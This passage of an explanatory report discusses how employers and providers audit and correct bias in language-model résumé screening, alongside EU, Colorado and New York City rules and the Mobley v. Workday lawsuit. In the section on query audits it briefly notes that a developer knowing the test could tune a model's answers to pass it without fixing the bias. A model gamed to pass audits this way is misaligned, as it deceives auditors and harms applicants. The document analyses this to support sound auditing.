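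The same temptation arises with prompts, and rewording one takes almost no effort. Suppose an employer tests 20 anti-bias instructions, each on a fresh sample of 500 people per group. If none of them works and the true gap stays at 4 points, there is still about a 69% chance that at least one will appear to bring the gap within half a point of zero.

The employer can protect itself by choosing an instruction using one set of applications and measuring the gap on a separate set. Black and colleagues also recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance, document every analysis and consider how the model would treat hypothetical populations. They point out that American courts already expect people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not random variation, and they argue that companies that claim to be fair should face comparable scrutiny.

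### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that queries cannot support a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the fault. And if the provider has put filters around the model, an outsider cannot examine the model and the filters separately.

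Cen and Alur put more weight on queries and consider query access the minimum every auditor should have, because an answer definitely comes from the system under examination, while other evidence is less conclusive. Query tests also protect trade secrets, cost less and still work after a developer changes its training method. Cen and Alur accept that these tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits also need log-probabilities or other information.

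The employer mainly wants to know how the complete system, including any filters and hidden instructions, treats applicants, and queries measure this directly. Karvonen and Marks found bias in three commercial models with queries alone, and needed access to internals only for the repair. But Casper and colleagues are right that queries can miss biases the tester doesn't think to look for. An employer that tests only names will miss a dialect penalty, however many names it tries.

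Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any procedure on a model without being able to copy its parameters. A provider could offer this through a special API or at a secure research site, backed by legal obligations like those that bind auditors in other industries.

The concept-swapping test for résumés proposed in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) would also depend on such access. Charnock and colleagues discuss wider access for outsiders, also in 2026, but for testing dangerous capabilities rather than bias. For hiring, a provider could run Karvonen and Marks's edit on its own machines and return two decisions for each application, one with the edit and one without. The employer would learn whether the race signal that the edit targets affects the decisions, without the provider having to reveal any activations.

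### When the provider retires the model

A repair also has to keep working when the provider replaces the model. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialized variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-5 users got six months' notice, from June 11 to December 11, 2026. OpenAI is giving GPT-4o users three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

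A correction fitted to one model can make its successor more biased. Suppose an employer canceled the 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo by raising the callback rate for Black applicants, then switched to the newer model, which favors Black applicants by 3.01 points. With the old correction still in place, that gap would grow to 5.13 points.

Three months is enough time to refit a correction if the employer has kept its past applications, along with the applicants' groups and outcomes. It can send those applications to the new model, refit the correction and test it on cases it has held back. An employer that kept only the old model's scores cannot do this because it has no applications to run through the new model.

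OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. An employer should also compare the gaps between groups. The employer will need its own software for this, because OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard for shutdown on November 30, 2026 and refers customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

Published research has the same problem. Xian and colleagues tested their correction on only one closed model, GPT-4o. After January 14, other researchers will not be able to repeat that experiment through the standard API.

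### Who should make the repair

The case for leaving repairs to providers is partly practical. A provider has the weights and the training data, and one good repair would reach every customer. Otherwise, thousands of employers would have to diagnose the same fault separately, many of them without a statistician or enough applicants for a reliable test. On a closed model, some repairs, such as editing the model's activations, can be made only by the provider.

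The counterargument is that a provider does not know what the model will be used to decide or about whom. In the Boston experiment, a repair that worked in one county failed in the next. A provider also cannot tell which criterion a deployer needs, since a lender may want equal error rates while an employer may be legally barred from setting separate cut-offs for racial groups. Tambe's team found that a hiring tool may need a different audit from a tool for credit decisions or customer service.

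Both arguments are sound, because providers are better placed to change the model and deployers are better placed to measure its effects. The hardest cases need both, such as a gap that appears only with a particular job description. The employer has the prompt that triggers the gap and the provider has the means to find its cause, so one of them has to share information it isn't used to sharing.

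### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates systems according to their risk, assigns duties to both providers and deployers. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to establish practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

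The employer in our example may itself count as a provider. Article 25 of the 2024 text gives a provider's duties to a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. Writing a prompt that turns a general model into a résumé screener could well count as such a change.

These duties are not yet in force because an amending regulation of July 8, 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in development. Companies therefore have little official guidance on how large a bias test should be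 or what gap is acceptable.

The amendment also removes an obstacle to testing. An employer cannot measure a racial gap without data on race, which European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to deployers, on the ground that their actions can also cause bias.

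The conditions are strict. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains that a company may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymized data would be inadequate, and that it must secure the sensitive data, limit its reuse and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The deletion requirement suits a periodic test but is harder to reconcile with a correction that uses every new applicant's ethnicity indefinitely.

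### Colorado and New York City

On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI law before that law had taken effect. The new act drops the earlier law's affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It covers decisions made from January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May 2026 that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay that date.

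Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about employment, housing, credit and several other areas. Developers must describe a tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and must notify deployers of material updates, including changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect the results. A deployer that has fitted a correction has reason to test it again after receiving such a notice.

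A deployer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the decision goes against an applicant, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role and how to request more information, including the version number. The applicant can ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision and does not simply defer to the tool. The deployer must provide this review only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer is entitled to know the main factors behind the output, but the act does not require the developer to disclose the model's weights. The deployer must also keep records for at least three years.

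Existing discrimination law still applies. When a biased tool leads to unlawful discrimination, a court divides the fault between developer and deployer according to their contributions. A contract that shifts liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party is generally void. Complying with the new act is not a defense. The attorney general enforces the act's requirements and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

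These protections may do little for an employer that sends job applications to a general-purpose model. A developer must provide documentation and update notices only if it marketed, configured or contracted the technology for consequential decisions. It is also not liable under the act's fault rules for uses it did not intend or contract for. If a provider never offered its model for hiring, the employer may receive no notice of updates and bear most of the blame for a biased decision.

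New York City regulates bias tests more directly. According to Cen and Alur, its Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit, with a public summary, before the first use of an automated employment decision tool and once a year after that. A provider could replace a hosted model twice between audits.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering how far a software company is responsible for its customers' hiring decisions. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025, the federal court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. The June 2026 ruling that let the case continue also covers claims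 of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026).

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to reject the proposed nationwide classes and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people in the age collective.

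Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been turned down and would report rejection whether or not the software played a part. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants, by age, at both kinds of employer.

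Such a comparison may be impossible with the present evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the company handed over contain no ages. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated and will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.
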